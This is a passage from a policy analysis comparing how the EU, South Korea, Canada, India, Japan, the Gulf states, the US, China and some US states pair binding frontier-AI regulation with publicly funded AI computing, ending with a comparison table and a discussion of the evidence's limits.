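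No gigafactory has a builder yet. EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids in November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that one group of bidders, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, wants to build in the Nordic and Baltic region.

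Companies will own most of what they build for the EU's AI gigafactories. EuroHPC and some of its member countries will buy computing time from them, so the public will have a right to use the machines for as long as it pays. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand for the operators. This arrangement may get the sites built with less public money, but governments will have less say over who uses the rest of the capacity. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) points out that the chips will still come from America.

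The gigafactories would also bring more European companies under the AI Act. At the speed assumed for Isambard-AI's chips, a site with 100,000 of them could reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so any serious attempt at a frontier model there would fall under the strictest duties. The European Commission would be enforcing the law against developers whose computing it had helped pay for, and it might hesitate to fine a company it had presented as Europe's answer to OpenAI. But it could write safety conditions into the contracts for computing time, which it can't do with OpenAI.

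### South Korea gives both jobs to one ministry

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The act also requires the government to support AI data centres, so, like SB 53, it combines regulation with computing policy.

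The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is less than the price of a single advanced AI chip, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer has more to fear from bad publicity or losing the government as a customer.

The computing programme is far more substantial. In 2025 the government set aside 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, to buy roughly 13,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Korean cloud companies would run. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country, up to 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

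The South Korean government also wanted a 51 per cent stake in a new national AI computing centre. No company bid in either of two rounds in 2025. The government then gave up majority control, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid. The EU has made a similar concession by leaving ownership of the gigafactories to industry. Governments that need private money for very large machines seem to have to accept less control over them.

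Some of South Korea's public chips go to a competition to build a national model. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams in August 2025 and eliminated two in January 2026. One of them, the cloud business of Naver, the country's largest internet company, had used part of a Chinese model in its entry. The ministry was strict about what counted as a Korean model because it was funding the competition to gain independence from foreign developers.

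The same ministry enforces the AI Basic Act. It will understand the models it regulates unusually well, since it helps choose the teams and supplies their chips. But if one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the ministry would have to act against its own project.

### Governments that mainly buy computing

In countries including Canada, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

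Canada came close to having both policies. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which ministers had proposed extending to general-purpose models, lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. The government had launched its computing strategy a month earlier, with C$2 billion (about US$1.4 billion) from the 2024 budget. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data centres, and up to C$300 million for helping smaller companies buy computing time. The AI company Cohere was to receive up to C$240 million of the money for private data centres.

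The November 2025 budget announced C$926 million for public AI computing, but C$800 million of that came from funds the government had already set aside. As in Britain, adding up the announcements would overstate the total. Like Britain, Canada lost its bill for reasons unrelated to computing. Ministers had promised the C$2 billion while the bill was still before Parliament, so the money can't have been a replacement for it.

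India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The mission subsidises chips that start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent from private data centres. By late 2025 these data centres had made about 38,000 chips available, nearly four times the original target. The average price was roughly 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour, well below the £2 an hour used earlier as a cloud price. In November 2025 the government decided that it didn't need a separate AI law for the time being. It has since required online platforms to label AI-generated content, but that rule doesn't cover how developers train or test their models.

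Japan's AI-specific law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no fines. Since January 2025, researchers and companies have been able to use ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which makes it slightly larger than Isambard-AI. The government has also subsidised domestic cloud companies. It plans to support chips and AI with more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by 2030, but comparing that sum with Britain's AIRR would be misleading because the plan is mostly industrial policy and much of the money is for chip factories.

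Much of the computing that Gulf states fund is commercial. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company that builds data centres and sells AI services. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI, and the partners planned to open the first part in 2026. The two governments may earn a return and gain influence from these projects, but local universities won't necessarily get to use the machines. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates has a general law on frontier AI developers, though both have data protection laws.

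The strictest conditions on this computing come from Washington. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met American security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have therefore accepted American rules about who may use their data centres.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments can send inspectors to their own frontier developers and order them to stop training. They don't have to make market access conditional on good behaviour, and they don't need public compute to have a domestic frontier model. They buy computing mainly for academic research, defence and industrial policy.

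The US federal government has no general law on frontier developers. It relies on voluntary testing, which President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 favoured, and on export controls, which let it withdraw a model within hours. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI regulation in court, so the Californian and New York rules might not survive in their present form.

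Federal spending on computing goes well beyond the NAIRR's donated resources. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia chips, as many as one of the EU's larger gigafactories. Nvidia and Oracle are building it with the department, and industry will share the capacity.

China regulates AI more directly. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment deals largely with political content and other illegal material, so it is a poor model for testing hacking or biological abilities. It does show that a government can check AI systems before release while its developers stay near the frontier. China also has a national programme to build data centres in its western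 provinces, and some cities give companies vouchers for computing. American export controls limit China's supply of chips, so its computing policy is partly meant to develop domestic replacements.

### Has anyone chosen regulation alone?

The British government cut funding for public computing in August 2024 while planning an AI bill, but it never offered the bill as a replacement for computing. Within a year it had restored the money without passing the bill.

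California comes closest to having regulation without public computing. Its developers have had binding duties since January 2026, while CalCompute, the state's public computing cluster, has no money. But the legislature wanted both, and state officials now want the cluster to make regulation work better. California also has frontier developers and some of the world's strongest computing departments, so its researchers have more alternatives to a public cluster than those in a middle power.

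The EU had more reason than other governments to rely on regulation instead of public computing. It can pass a law binding 27 countries at little cost to itself, but its budget is only about 1 per cent of their combined income. Yet after the EU passed the law, the Commission spent two years persuading member states and companies to pay for computers, which suggests that regulation could not take the place of computing.

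Some poorer countries may test whether regulation can replace public computing. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. Neither country could easily afford a national supercomputer the size of Isambard-AI. If they pass those laws, they will have regulation without much public computing, but because they lack the money rather than because they think the law is enough. Brazil is trying to do both, with an AI law in progress and a 23-billion-real AI plan that includes a supercomputer.

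Some governments fund AI computing without regulating AI developers. Switzerland has no AI law of its own, but its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 of the chips that Isambard-AI uses, and Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model. This approach is far more common than regulating developers without funding AI, since many more countries have sovereign AI projects than impose binding duties on developers.

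Part of the reason is probably political. A new computing centre pleases universities, local businesses and suppliers, while a minister who proposes a law on OpenAI has to deal with the company and perhaps with the American government.

| Government | Binding rules on frontier developers | Public or state-backed computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | | |
| European Union | AI Act; fines possible since August 2026 | 19 AI factories in place; up to seven gigafactories out to tender, with about €1bn of EU money firm |
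| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; very small fines | About 13,000 chips bought with 2025 funds; up to 50,000 more agreed; national model project |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Empire AI, running since late 2024; over $500m, partly private |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | CalCompute planned, with no funding |
| **Mainly computing** | | |
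| Canada | None; bill lapsed in January 2025 | C$2bn strategy, plus about C$126m of new money in 2025 |
| India | None; labelling rules for platforms | $1.2bn over five years; about 38,000 subsidised chips |
| Japan | None with penalties | ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 chips; subsidies for cloud companies |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | None | Large commercial data centres with state backing |
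| Britain | None; clause in a cybersecurity bill | AIRR running; two £750m machines planned |
| **Hosts of the main developers** | | |
| United States (federal) | No general law; export controls | NAIRR; 100,000-chip Solstice machine announced |
| China | Security assessment before public release | National data-centre programme; local vouchers |

### Richer governments can afford both

The four governments with both policies are all rich, so their choices don't show that a poor country needs both. They could pay for a regulator and a supercomputer, so they didn't have to find out whether the regulator would have been enough. Finding out would require comparing countries with similar incomes and universities, some of which had regulated frontier developers without buying computing, but no such group of countries exists yet.

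Wealth doesn't explain everything, though. California left CalCompute out of an annual budget of more than $300 billion. Canada is richer per person than South Korea but has no law on frontier developers. Both gaps resulted from political decisions as much as from cost.

Each available study also measures only one of the two policies. Schwab and colleagues deliberately leave out compute access and industrial strategy, and CNAS counts projects rather than laws. A small country that passed a strict law and decided against a supercomputer would be hard to identify, because governments rarely announce decisions not to buy something.

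The table also can't show which combination works best. Most of the laws have been in force for a year or less, and many of the largest machines don't exist yet. If South Korea's start-ups do well in 2028, the cause might be the public chips or Samsung's and Naver's much larger private supply. Similarly, a Californian developer might prevent an accident because of SB 53, the lawsuit against OpenAI, or a decision it would have made anyway.
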